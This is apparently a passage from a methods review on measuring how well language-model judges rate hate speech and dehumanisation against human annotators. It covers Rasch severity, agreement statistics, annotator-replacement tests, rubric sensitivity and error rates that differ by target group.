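Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech survey to nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three now have successors. Their main comparison with human raters used 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

The table shows three measures of agreement for seven of the questions. The first two columns give alpha among people and among models. The third gives the average weighted kappa between each model and the median human answer. Weighted kappa corrects for chance, as alpha does, and penalises a three-step gap between answers nine times as heavily as a one-step gap. The last column uses the square root of human alpha to estimate how well one person would correlate with a large crowd.

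| Question | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Kappa, model and median person | One person and the crowd (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.920 | 0.90 |
| Insult | 0.724 | 0.842 | 0.874 | 0.85 |
| Inferior status | 0.542 | 0.734 | 0.815 | 0.74 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.553 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.74 |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.872 | 0.83 |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.791 | 0.80 |
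| Hate speech | 0.662 | 0.861 | 0.700 | 0.81 |

On dehumanisation, the average model's kappa of 0.728 is close to the estimate of 0.74 for one ordinary person, which suggests that the two did about equally well. The estimate is rough and probably slightly too high, because weighted kappa also penalises differences in level that a correlation ignores. The kappa is higher than the human alpha of 0.553, but this doesn't show that models agree with people better than people agree with each other. The alpha compares individuals, while the kappa compares a model with the median of over 200 people, whose individual errors mostly cancel out.

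The models agreed with each other on dehumanisation more than people did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since they may make the same mistakes. They did worst on the general question of whether a comment is hate speech, where they agreed with each other very well (0.861) but matched the median human rating less well than one person probably would.

### Separating the comment from the rater

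Two raters may disagree about which comments are worse, or only about how bad a comment must be before they say so. The many-facet Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol use separates these two kinds of disagreement, which a single agreement figure cannot do. In this model, the log-odds of a rater giving answer *k* rather than the one below it are *h* − *d* − *s* − *tₖ*, where *h* is the comment's hatefulness, *d* is the question's difficulty, *s* is the rater's severity and *tₖ* is the threshold for answer *k*. Difficulty is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for it.

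In an invented example, two raters are asked how strongly they agree that a comment is dehumanising. Ann has a severity of −0.5 and Ben has a severity of 0. The comment's hatefulness equals the question's difficulty, so *h* − *d* is 0, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For the step from "neither" to "agree", Ben's log-odds are 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so he is 0.61 times as likely to pick "agree" as "neither". Ann's log-odds are 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so she is equally likely to pick either. Repeating this calculation for every step gives the probability of each answer.

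| Answer | Ann (severity −0.5) | Ben (severity 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 2% | 5% |
| Disagree | 13% | 24% |
| Neither | 36% | 40% |
| Agree | 36% | 24% |
| Strongly agree | 13% | 5% |

At every step, Ann's odds of moving up are 1.65 times Ben's, because e^0.5 is 1.65. As a result, she has a 49% chance of calling the comment dehumanising and he has a 30% chance. Yet in this model they rank comments in the same order, apart from random variation. The gap between them counts as disagreement in alpha, but a researcher who has estimated their severities can subtract it.

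A gap of this size is realistic, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a severity of −0.26 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had −0.76.

### More lenient overall, stricter on dehumanisation

Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale by fixing the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily across the survey as a whole. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the median person, at −0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 was at −0.49, and Llama 3.3 70B, by far the least capable of the nine, was at −1.27. At the same difficulty and threshold, Llama's odds of moving up a step on the response scale were about three times GPT-5.4's.

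The researchers also found that, among 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (r = 0.52). Today's models might be closer still, but capability explains only just over a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company sometimes differed widely. A model's severity also shifts with the order of the questions and the group that a comment targets.

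Severity also varied between questions. To measure this, the researchers added an adjustment to the equation for each model on each question. A positive adjustment means the model is stricter on that question than expected from its overall severity. The adjustments were generally positive for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and negative for all nine models on the general hate speech question.

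A positive adjustment doesn't necessarily make a model stricter than people. A model with an overall severity of −0.5 and an adjustment of 0.3 on dehumanisation would have a net severity of −0.2 and would still flag more readily than a rater at 0. An adjustment of 0.8 would raise its net severity to 0.3, and it would flag less readily than that rater. The results show that models are generally stricter on dehumanisation than they are overall, but not that every model is stricter than the median person.

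On some comments, the models were clearly stricter than people about applying labels. For a comment that swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language, 65.2% of the people who rated it labelled it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models (22.2%) did. Another comment describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it as violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as calling for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol chose these comments from among the largest disagreements, so the typical gap is much smaller.

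They conclude that models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do, but apply the "hate speech" label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad labelling. The models' literal reading seems defensible in the case of the immigrant. Telling someone rudely to learn a language is hostile, but it doesn't compare them to an animal, the survey's only example of dehumanisation. Many human raters may have used "dehumanising" to mean something like "deeply disrespectful".

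This seems to conflict with the finding of Saffari and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mistook insults for dehumanisation. But their annotators had to choose one type of hate per post, whereas the crowd-workers in Measuring Hate Speech could rate the same comment as insulting, humiliating and dehumanising. A judge could easily label content dehumanising too often by the annotators' standard and too rarely by the crowd's. The models in the newer study also came out about a year later, which may explain some of the difference.

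### Five answers that work like two

The Rasch model also shows whether raters use the answer options as intended. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before, so the thresholds between options should rise. The language models' thresholds were out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

If a model's threshold for moving from "disagree" to "neither" is 1 and its threshold for moving from "neither" to "agree" is −1, then "neither" is never its most likely answer. As comments become more hateful, its most likely answer goes straight from "disagree" to "agree", so the middle of the five-point scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

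People seem to have had similar trouble with the dehumanisation question. In the human version of the scale, Sachdeva and Boudol merged its original five categories into two because this made the measurements fit better. Disordered thresholds are therefore a reason to doubt the answer options rather than the models specifically. Still, it is risky to average a judge's ratings from 0 to 4 as though the steps were meaningful. Alpha would not reveal this problem, since the models agreed with each other quite well on both dehumanisation and violence.

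The models ranked comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from human ratings and another from the models' ratings alone, the rank correlation between the two scales was 0.916 across 5,990 comments. A uniform difference in severity between the models and people doesn't affect this figure, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

However, the correlation is for overall hatefulness, which combines all ten questions, including easier ones about sentiment and respect, so it doesn't show that models rank comments equally well on dehumanisation alone. Dehumanisation also ranked higher in difficulty on the models' scale than on the human scale. The correlation of 0.916 gives some support for using models to judge which of two forums is more hateful, but not for using them to estimate what share of comments is dehumanising, because that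 share depends directly on the judge's threshold.

### Agreement measures for subjective labels

Ordinary agreement measures have another weakness when a task is subjective. If people disagree with each other a lot, their agreement with any model will also be low, even if the model shares their general outlook. Cross-replication reliability, which Wong and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to correct for this. It compares two groups of raters and divides the agreement between them by a typical value for the agreement within them:

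normalised agreement = κ between groups / √(κ within group 1 × κ within group 2).

If agreement is 0.4 among people, among models, and between people and models, the result is 1, which means the models differ from people no more than people differ from one another.

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to hate speech. They asked three small models from 2024 and early 2025 for yes-or-no labels on three collections, including part of Measuring Hate Speech. On that part, alpha was 0.50 among people and −0.01 among the models, but the normalised agreement between the two groups was 0.41. On the other two collections, it was 0.36 and 0.41. Piot and colleagues conclude that the models partly capture human patterns of labelling, even though they can't replace human annotators.

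The figure of 0.41 makes the agreement between people and models look stronger than it was. Before correction, the agreement was only about 0.12. The formula divides this by about 0.30, because the average kappa was only 0.17 between pairs of models and 0.50 between pairs of people. The correction is useful for testing whether two groups have similar tendencies, but a researcher who uses the models' labels also gets the noise in them.

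Treating the models as a group also hid large differences between them. Mistral Nemo had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority on Measuring Hate Speech, while the Llama and DeepSeek models had kappas close to zero. These figures may be unreliable. On another collection, HateXplain, the study reports a kappa of 0.03 for Llama, but it also reports that Llama missed 2,794 hateful posts and raised 691 false alarms, which would give a kappa of about 0.5 if these counts cover all 20,109 posts.

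Piot and colleagues also tested whether the models' labels could at least rank other classifiers in the same order as human labels. They simulated classifiers of varying quality by randomly flipping different shares of the human labels, then scored each one against both human and model labels. Nemo's labels produced almost the same ranking as the human labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 or higher on all three collections, but DeepSeek's labels largely reversed the ranking on Measuring Hate Speech (−0.75).

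This was an easy test for a judge to pass, because random errors lower a classifier's score against almost any labels that are positively related to the human ones. Real classifiers make systematic errors, which a judge may share. If both label fierce insults as dehumanisation, for example, the classifier's score will be too high.

### Can a model replace an annotator?

Researchers cannot decide from an agreement score alone whether a model matches human annotators well enough to use as a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for making this decision. They compare the model with each human annotator by measuring which better matches the remaining annotators.

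Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have labelled 100 posts. The test first leaves out Ann and checks whether she or the model agrees more with Ben and Cat on each post. If the model does better on 25 posts, Ann does better on 15, and they tie on 60, the model is at least as good as Ann on 85% of posts, and she is at least as good as the model on 75%. The test subtracts a margin from Ann's figure because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points for crowd-workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. With the crowd-worker margin, the model needs to beat 65%, and its 85% is significantly higher (t-test, p ≈ 0.001). The test then repeats this for Ben and Cat, correcting for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

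Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models of GPT-4o's generation. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. None of the datasets was about dehumanisation. A model could also pass on one aspect of a task and fail on another. With skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A model that passed on animal comparisons might likewise fail on portrayals of people as cold.

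The researchers also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority's answer. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but less so if a minority of annotators notice something the others miss, such as a slur that only members of the targeted group recognise. High disagreement also makes the test hard to pass, because it becomes uncertain whether the model or the human annotator matches the others better.

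The test needs the same people to label many of the same posts, which crowd-workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw a random sample of posts with three human labels each, replace one of the three with the model's label, and recalculate alpha. The model passes if this replacement almost never lowers alpha by more than

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

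For explicit dehumanisation in English, the crowd's alpha is 0.393, and the margin allows a drop of 0.06. If a language model judge replaced one worker in three, alpha would have to stay above about 0.33, with enough posts to rule out chance. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 posts are often enough.

They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because the margin grows as people agree less. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Under this rule, researchers could test a judge on implicit dehumanisation as a whole in English (alpha 0.286), but not on portrayals of people as irrational, cold or interchangeable. For those categories, they would first need labels on which people agree more.

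Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). When each model used its best prompt, the pass rate rose to 47%. None of the eleven text models tested on Measuring Hate Speech passed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. This is the most direct evidence that recent models are not yet interchangeable with crowd annotators on this kind of material, though a model could fail on one of the survey's questions and pass on another.

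The models may have failed partly because they differ from people in severity, or how readily they flag comments. Alpha counts this difference as disagreement, so a model that ranks comments well but flags them too readily can still lower a panel's alpha. People also differ in severity, but a model much stricter or more lenient than most of them will tend to lower alpha more than a typical person would. If severity is the main cause, researchers could correct much of the problem by adjusting the model's cut-off using a sample of human labels. A new cut-off would not help if the models misread particular kinds of comment, and the test cannot show which of these problems caused the failure.

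A model can also pass the test and still disagree with particular groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, with annotators divided into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test drew from all annotators together, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

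## How rubric wording changes the scores

How readily a judge flags posts depends on its rubric as well as on the model. The same model can give quite different results for the same posts under different rubrics. At least four parts of a rubric can matter: the definition of dehumanisation, the examples, the answer options, and the order of the questions if there are several. Studies often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

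### Answer options and cut-offs

In tests by Saffari and colleagues, changing the answer options greatly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. The table shows its results on their harder test set, in which every post is hateful and half are dehumanising. The sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Prompt | Counts as dehumanising | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
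|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, yes or no | "Yes" | 54.2% | 97% | 12% |
| Five examples, three labels | "Subtle" or "blatant" | 53.9% | 98% | 9% |
| Five examples, three labels | "Blatant" only | 78.4% | 92% | 65% |

The stricter cut-off, rather than the examples that Saffari and colleagues credit, may explain the rise from 54.2% to 78.4%. In the middle row, where Claude had the examples and the three labels but a lenient cut-off, it did no better than with a plain yes-or-no question. Its score improved only when "subtle" no longer counted as dehumanising.

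The last two rows score the same answers in two ways, so subtracting one from the other shows how Claude used each label.

| Highest label for any group in the post | Dehumanising posts | Other hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 833 | 318 |
| Subtle | 57 | 502 |
| None | 16 | 86 |

Claude used the label "subtle" mainly for posts that the annotators considered hateful in some other way. Counting that label as dehumanisation catches 57 more dehumanising posts but adds 502 false alarms. When Claude could only answer yes or no, it presumably answered yes for most of these doubtful posts.

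The gain came with the stricter cut-off, but the examples may have contributed to it. A stricter cut-off requires a middle label, and the examples all illustrated "blatant" dehumanisation, so they may have taught Claude where to set the cut-off. The study can't separate the two effects because it tested neither a prompt with examples and a yes-or-no answer nor one with three labels and no examples.

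The same change of prompt did not help every model. Qwen2.5 7B followed Claude's pattern, with an accuracy of 55.2% for the yes-or-no question, 56.5% with the lenient cut-off and 68.4% with the strict one. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the easier test set fell from 67.4% with the yes-or-no question to 54.7% with examples, three labels and the strict cut-off.

### Swapping the examples

Saffari and colleagues also tried a second set of five examples, which is a cleaner test because the instructions and answer options stayed the same. With the strict cut-off, Claude's accuracy on the harder set fell from 78.4% to 71.5%. Its sensitivity rose from 92% to 95%, but its specificity fell from 65% to 48%, adding 154 false alarms.

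Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper reports results for the prompt without examples twice, once alongside each set, and Claude's accuracy differs by only 0.3 percentage points between the two.

The content of the examples may explain it. Four of the five examples in the first set compare people to animals or insects, or call them subhuman. The second set has rats, snakes and a tick, but it also has a post that says immigrants are really "invaders", which doesn't compare anyone to an animal or an object. A model given this post as an example of blatant dehumanisation could reasonably apply the same label to many other angry posts about immigrants. This is a guess, since nobody has rerun the test without that example.

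Seven points is a large difference to get from a choice that many researchers would make in a few minutes. The comparison covered only two sets of examples, so the range across all reasonable sets is probably wider.

### Definitions

Mendelsohn and Budak compared two prompts for using language models to find metaphors about immigrants. The simple prompt names only the seven concepts to look for, such as vermin and water. The descriptive prompt also defines metaphor and briefly explains each concept. For example, it describes vermin as small animals that spread disease or destroy crops, livestock or property.

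The table gives the ROC-AUC for each model without the added vector scores. The columns differ in how many annotators had to see a metaphor in a tweet for it to count as metaphorical.

| Model and prompt | At least 10% | At least 30% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, simple | 0.688 | 0.643 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, descriptive | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.782 |
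| GPT-4o, descriptive | 0.626 | 0.684 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, descriptive | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.497 |

At the main threshold of 30%, the descriptive prompt helped GPT-4-Turbo, made almost no difference to GPT-4o and left Llama performing no better than chance. The benefit to the GPT models also depended on the threshold, because the descriptive prompt made both of them better at finding metaphors that nearly everyone noticed and worse at finding ones that only a few people noticed. The better prompt therefore depends partly on whose idea of a metaphor the judge should match.

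Llama's collapse may have little to do with understanding. Its ROC-AUC for both vermin and war was exactly 0.500, and adding its scores to the vector scores left the vector results for those concepts unchanged. Both results would occur if Llama had given every tweet a score of zero. Yet its ROC-AUC for finding metaphors of any kind was 0.656, much better than chance, so it evidently still detected some. It may have stopped assigning them to concepts, or written the concept names in a form the scoring program didn't recognise.

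The way the test tweets were chosen also inflates GPT-4-Turbo's gain. Mendelsohn and Budak used that model with the simple prompt to select tweets for annotation, and for each concept it had found a metaphor in four-fifths of the tweets they selected. The test set therefore contains an unusually large number of the simple prompt's false positives, which puts that prompt at a disadvantage.

The two prompts differ in scope and in the order they list the concepts, as well as in their definitions. The descriptive prompt is limited to metaphors about immigrants or immigration, while the simple one covers every metaphorical word in the tweet.

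In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) took rival definitions of six concepts from published research and had three recent models label the same texts under each one, changing only the definition. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing what they required. If a rival definition changes many more labels than a paraphrase does, the model is responding to the definition's content and not just its wording.

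Rival definitions changed more labels than paraphrases did for every concept and every model. For protest, rival definitions changed 39.5% to 47.1% of the labels, depending on the model, while paraphrases changed 5.6% to 12.0%. One text described nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models labelled it a protest under the 2021 edition of a codebook but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes pickets by striking workers. All three cited that exclusion.

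The effect looks much smaller for hate speech, the concept closest to dehumanisation. Rival definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, and paraphrases changed 1.4% to 2.2%. However, the models labelled at most 3.3% of these texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled between 0.7% and 3.3% of the 600 texts as hate speech, or about 4 to 20 texts. The labels from the definitions at those two extremes can match on more than 97% of the texts, but the fivefold difference in the amount of hate speech found would matter more to a researcher who wants to know how common it is.

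Nobody has published the same test for dehumanisation. Rubric wording could well have a large effect on the scores, because the rival definitions classify even common posts, such as "they have no manners", differently. The effect may be smaller than it was for the protest texts, though, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases.

### Definitions written by experts

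*Tell Me What You Know About Sexism* (Reuver, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested definitions of sexism from nine researchers who study it. Each expert first wrote a definition alone, then talked with GPT-3.5, chose the best definition it produced, and edited a definition into a "co-created" version. GPT-4o used each of the resulting 27 definitions to label 2,500 texts from five collections.

The expert-written definitions appeared to do much worse than the model-written and co-created ones. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist texts) was 0.532 with the expert-written definitions, 0.765 with the model-written ones and 0.762 with the co-created ones.

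Some of the experts' definitions would be hard for anyone to apply to a text. One defines sexism as a set of behaviours or qualities that people are supposed to show to fit traditional gender roles. Another calls it a view of an identity that rests on social beliefs and may not reflect people's actual abilities, without mentioning sex or gender. Length does not explain the gap well. The experts' definitions averaged 34 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's averaged 120, but the longer expert definitions tended to do worse than the shorter ones on all five collections.

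When Reuver and colleagues repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.7, the gap nearly disappeared. The averages were 0.748 for expert-written definitions, 0.760 for model-written and 0.762 for co-created. Llama 3.1 70B also showed no advantage for the model-written definitions (0.699) over the expert-written ones (0.703).

More randomness should not turn a poor judge into a good one. The second run also cut the maximum answer length from 200 tokens to 20, so one possible cause is that the program mishandled longer answers in the first run. Whatever the cause, the study is weak evidence that experts write bad definitions, and better evidence that a single run with one model and one setting can give a badly misleading result.

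### Question order

Question order affects the scores when a judge answers several questions about the same post. The Measuring Hate Speech survey, for example, normally starts with sentiment and ends with genocide. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed that order for nine models, most became more severe, meaning that they flagged less.

The change was statistically significant for only four models: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. These were also the four least capable of the nine on a general index. The researchers express the effect as an odds ratio,

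odds ratio = e^(severity in reversed order − severity in original order),

and report values from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS. Suppose that GPT-OSS is equally likely to answer "agree" or "neither" about some comment in the original order, so its odds of choosing "agree" over "neither" are 1. In the reversed order, they fall to 1/1.84, or 0.54. Its chance of choosing "agree" when it picks one of the two falls from 50% to 35%. For MiniMax, it would fall to 43%.

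One explanation is that a model may rate a crude insult as mild by contrast when it has just read a question about mass killing. If so, the effect should shrink as models improve, since the more capable models showed no significant change.

However, the printed prompts differ in wording as well as order. The original question on whether the comment dehumanises the group includes the example "e.g., by comparing them to an animal", which the reversed version leaves out. The published figures therefore can't separate the effects of order and wording for dehumanisation. The odds ratios combine all ten questions, so the missing example probably accounts for only a small part of them.

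The reversal was incomplete in two other ways. The questions about attacking or defending a group and about hate speech stayed at the end. The answer template also kept its original order, so the models read the genocide question first but still answered the sentiment question first. A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, so reversing the order of the answers as well might have had a bigger effect.

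Sachdeva and Boudol also asked eight of the models each question separately, which removes order effects. This made little difference to most of them, but MiniMax's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, so its odds of moving up a step were nearly 1.9 times as high as when it answered all the questions together.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of question order with only two questions. They asked seven models whether each of 3,000 tweets was offensive and whether it was hate speech, and kept the definitions the same. Compared with asking the questions separately, asking about offensiveness first raised the share of tweets labelled hate speech by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and asking about hate speech first lowered it by an average of 0.7 points. The effect of asking about offensiveness first had a standard deviation of about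 6 points across models, so it could easily be negative for any particular model.

The researchers also varied whether the models saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether they had to state their confidence. Across combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range reflects differences between models, but design choices also contributed.

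People are also sensitive to such choices. When human annotators labelled the same tweets using five versions of the task, the share they called hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across versions. For the models, it was 5.1 points across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence. The comparison is rough because the human and model versions were not identical.

### Seed words and thresholds

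Defenders of model judges can reply that word lists also depend on the researcher's choices. The seed words, the rule for combining scores and the cut-off can affect the result at least as much as a prompt does.

The lexical detectors of Saffari and colleagues are an extreme example. On the harder test set, the vermin detector had an F1 of 53.9%, while a detector that also required the other three components had an F1 of 0.7%. Both rules seem defensible, since all four components come from the same theory of dehumanisation.

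Seed words matter too. In the earlier invented example, "migrants" was at (2, 1), "rats" at (1, 3) and "cockroaches" at (1, 7). Because "rats" was three times as common as "cockroaches", it counted three times as much. This put the vermin vector at (1, 4) and gave an association of 0.65. With "rats" as the only seed word it would be

(2 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√5 × √10) = 0.71,

and with "cockroaches" alone it would be 0.57. The association for "Americans" would be 0.54 with "rats" and 0.38 with "cockroaches". Migrants come out closer to vermin than Americans do either way, but a researcher who counted any association above 0.6 as dehumanising would reach opposite conclusions about migrants.

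Mendelsohn and Budak acknowledge that their choice of seed sentences may affect their results. Their sentences for vermin include "They sneak in", which could raise the vermin score of a tweet that merely describes people crossing a border illegally. "They capture them" appears in their lists for both animals and war. Mendelsohn and Budak did not test how much different sentences would change the scores.

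With a word list, one can inspect these choices and calculate their effects. Anyone can remove "cockroaches" from a list, recompute the score and see exactly how much that word contributed. A prompt is just as easy to read, but one has to run the model to find out how the wording affects the scores. Few people would have guessed from the two sets of examples that one would give Claude a specificity of 65% and the other 48%.

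### What a study should report

A study that uses a model judge should print the full prompt, including the examples, answer options and answer template. Readers could notice the missing animal example only because Sachdeva and Boudol printed both their prompts. Reiter and colleagues recommend also reporting the model version, the temperature, the date, and whether the judge saw posts singly or in groups.

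The study should also try several wordings, because a judge can give very consistent labels when the same prompt is repeated and still depend heavily on how the researcher set up the task. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, a model's labels had a median kappa of 0.91 across repeated runs of one design, but only 0.76 between designs.

At least one of the new wordings should be a paraphrase and at least one should use a rival definition, as in the study by Mamaev and colleagues. If the paraphrase changes many labels, the prompt needs revising. If the rival definition changes no more labels than the paraphrase does, the labels probably reflect the model's existing concept of dehumanisation rather than the definition in the prompt, and researchers should not present them as measurements under that definition.

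The study should report the spread of scores, not just the best one. The usual margin of error covers only chance differences in which posts were sampled. For the share of the 3,000 tweets labelled hate speech, it was about 1.7 percentage points either way. Adding the variation between runs and designs raised it to 11.4 points, and adding the choice of model raised it to 17.7. Researchers who want to pick the best prompt or cut-off should do so on one set of labelled posts and report its accuracy on another.

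These precautions matter most for claims about how common dehumanisation is, because much of the error may cancel out when a researcher uses one fixed rubric to compare two forums or two years. But Reiter and colleagues point out that the error cancels only if the rubric affects both sides equally. A rubric whose examples are all about immigrants, for instance, might make a judge more likely to flag posts about immigrants than posts about women.

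## Errors that depend on the group described

Researchers often want to know whether writers dehumanise one group more than another. A judge whose error rates differ between the groups can produce a large difference where none exists, while one with the same error rates for both will still tend to rank the groups correctly.

Suppose that 5% of the texts about each of two groups, A and B, are dehumanising. The judge's sensitivity is 80% for both groups, but its specificity is 95% for A and 85% for B. The share of texts it flags is

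share flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

The judge would flag 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%, for A and 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 18.25%, for B. A researcher who treated these figures as the true shares would conclude that writers dehumanise B about twice as often as A, although the true share is 5% for both. The errors can also reverse the ranking. If the true shares were 6% for A and 4% for B, the judge would flag 9.5% for A and 17.6% for B.

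Differences in specificity distort the comparison between groups more than differences in sensitivity do, because nearly all the texts are not dehumanising. If the groups differed by 10 points in sensitivity but had the same specificity, the flagged shares would differ by only half a point.

### False alarms and misses by group

The most direct evidence on dehumanisation comes from Saffari and colleagues, who counted the errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 7B for each target group in their harder test set, where every post is hateful. Mistral mistook other kinds of hate for dehumanisation especially often when the targets were gay men, Chinese people or trans people. Claude also made this mistake often for some of these groups, but less often than Mistral. Mistral most often missed dehumanisation of groups such as refugees and South Asians, while Claude most often missed it for groups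 such as lesbians and immigrants.

The researchers divided each group's errors by all the texts about that group, dehumanising or not, so the ratios depend on the mix of texts as well as on the model. Suppose that a judge has the same specificity, 65%, for two groups with 100 texts each. If 80 of the texts about the first group are not dehumanising, compared with 20 for the second, the judge will raise 28 false alarms about the first group and 7 about the second.

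The mix of dehumanising and other hateful posts seems to differ a lot between groups. The paper doesn't report this mix, but one can estimate it from the number of texts about each group in the two test sets. Both sets contain the same 906 dehumanising posts, but the harder set has 906 other hateful posts and the easier one has 414. If the harder set has D dehumanising posts and O other hateful posts about a group, the easier set should have about D + 0.457 × O hateful posts about it. The harder set has 187 posts about women and the easier one has 99, so about 25 of the 187 are dehumanising and about 162 are hateful in other ways.

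The table repeats this calculation for several groups. The last two columns show the ratios expected if Claude had its overall sensitivity (92%) and specificity (65%) for every group.

| Group | Posts in harder set | Estimated share dehumanising | Expected misses / all posts | Expected false alarms / all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 385 | 76% | 6% | 8% |
| Refugees | 68 | 70% | 6% | 10% |
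| Immigrants | 89 | 69% | 6% | 11% |
| South Asians | 45 | 63% | 5% | 13% |
| Trans people | 70 | 42% | 3% | 20% |
| Muslims | 113 | 27% | 2% | 26% |
| Women | 187 | 13% | 1% | 30% |

These estimates are rough because they depend on which posts the researchers happened to sample, and the true share for women could easily be twice as high. But they suggest that even a judge with no group bias would have high miss ratios for refugees, immigrants and South Asians, and a fairly high false-alarm ratio for trans people. The mix can't explain everything, though. If it did, women and Muslims would have the highest false-alarm ratios in the table, and Saffari and colleagues do not single out either group.

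Qwen, Mistral and GPT had much lower F1 scores for women, Muslims and trans people than for other groups. This may be because these three groups have the lowest estimated shares of dehumanising posts, and F1 tends to fall as that share falls. Claude's F1 scores were fairly even across groups, though slightly lower for trans people and women.

Some of the samples are also small. Gay men, Chinese people and lesbians are not among the fifteen most common targets in the harder set, so each has at most 29 posts. If a model made 14 errors on 28 posts, the 95% confidence interval for its error ratio would run from 33% to 67%. The researchers also selected the groups with the highest ratios, and groups with few posts are more likely to rank highest by chance.

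Saffari and colleagues describe these errors as statistically significant, but they tested only whether each error rate was above zero, which a single error is enough to show. The test provides no evidence that a model's error rate is higher for gay men than for other groups.

### Nine models and fourteen groups

Sachdeva and Boudol used a far larger dataset of 5,990 comments for which at least three-quarters of the human raters agreed on a single target group. They added a term to their Rasch model for each pairing of a language model with a group, to measure how much the language model's severity changes when a comment targets that group.

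Each term is reported as an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means the model flags comments about the group less readily than expected, and a ratio below 1 means it flags them more readily.

Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at the 10% level, the loosest the researchers mark. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, more capable models generally flagged less readily than expected and less capable ones more readily. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target group.

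"Expected" here means relative to human ratings and to the model's own overall severity. A significant term means that a model and the human raters treat a group differently, but it doesn't show which of them is right. If the raters tended to underestimate hostility toward Muslims, an even-handed model would appear to flag it too readily. The terms also cover the whole hatefulness scale, so a model could treat comments about Muslims differently on sentiment and respect but not on dehumanisation.

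The result for gay targets seems to contradict Saffari and colleagues' finding that models over-flag posts about gay men, probably because that finding is weak. It comes mainly from Mistral 7B, a much less capable model, and from at most 29 posts. The dataset also has a separate, larger category for "gay people", with 56 posts, which Saffari and colleagues do not mention as a problem. Both results could still be true, because they measure different things. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person overall, so a model could be slightly less ready to flag comments about gay people than other comments and still produce many false alarms about them.

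### Changing only the group's name

Real posts about different groups also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the group, researchers can write one sentence, insert each group's name in turn, and compare the results. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) found that most systems gave sentences higher scores for anger, fear and sadness when the person in them had an African American name rather than a European American one.

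Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran such a test on four current models in September 2026. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Each template comes in seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group they calculated

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups.

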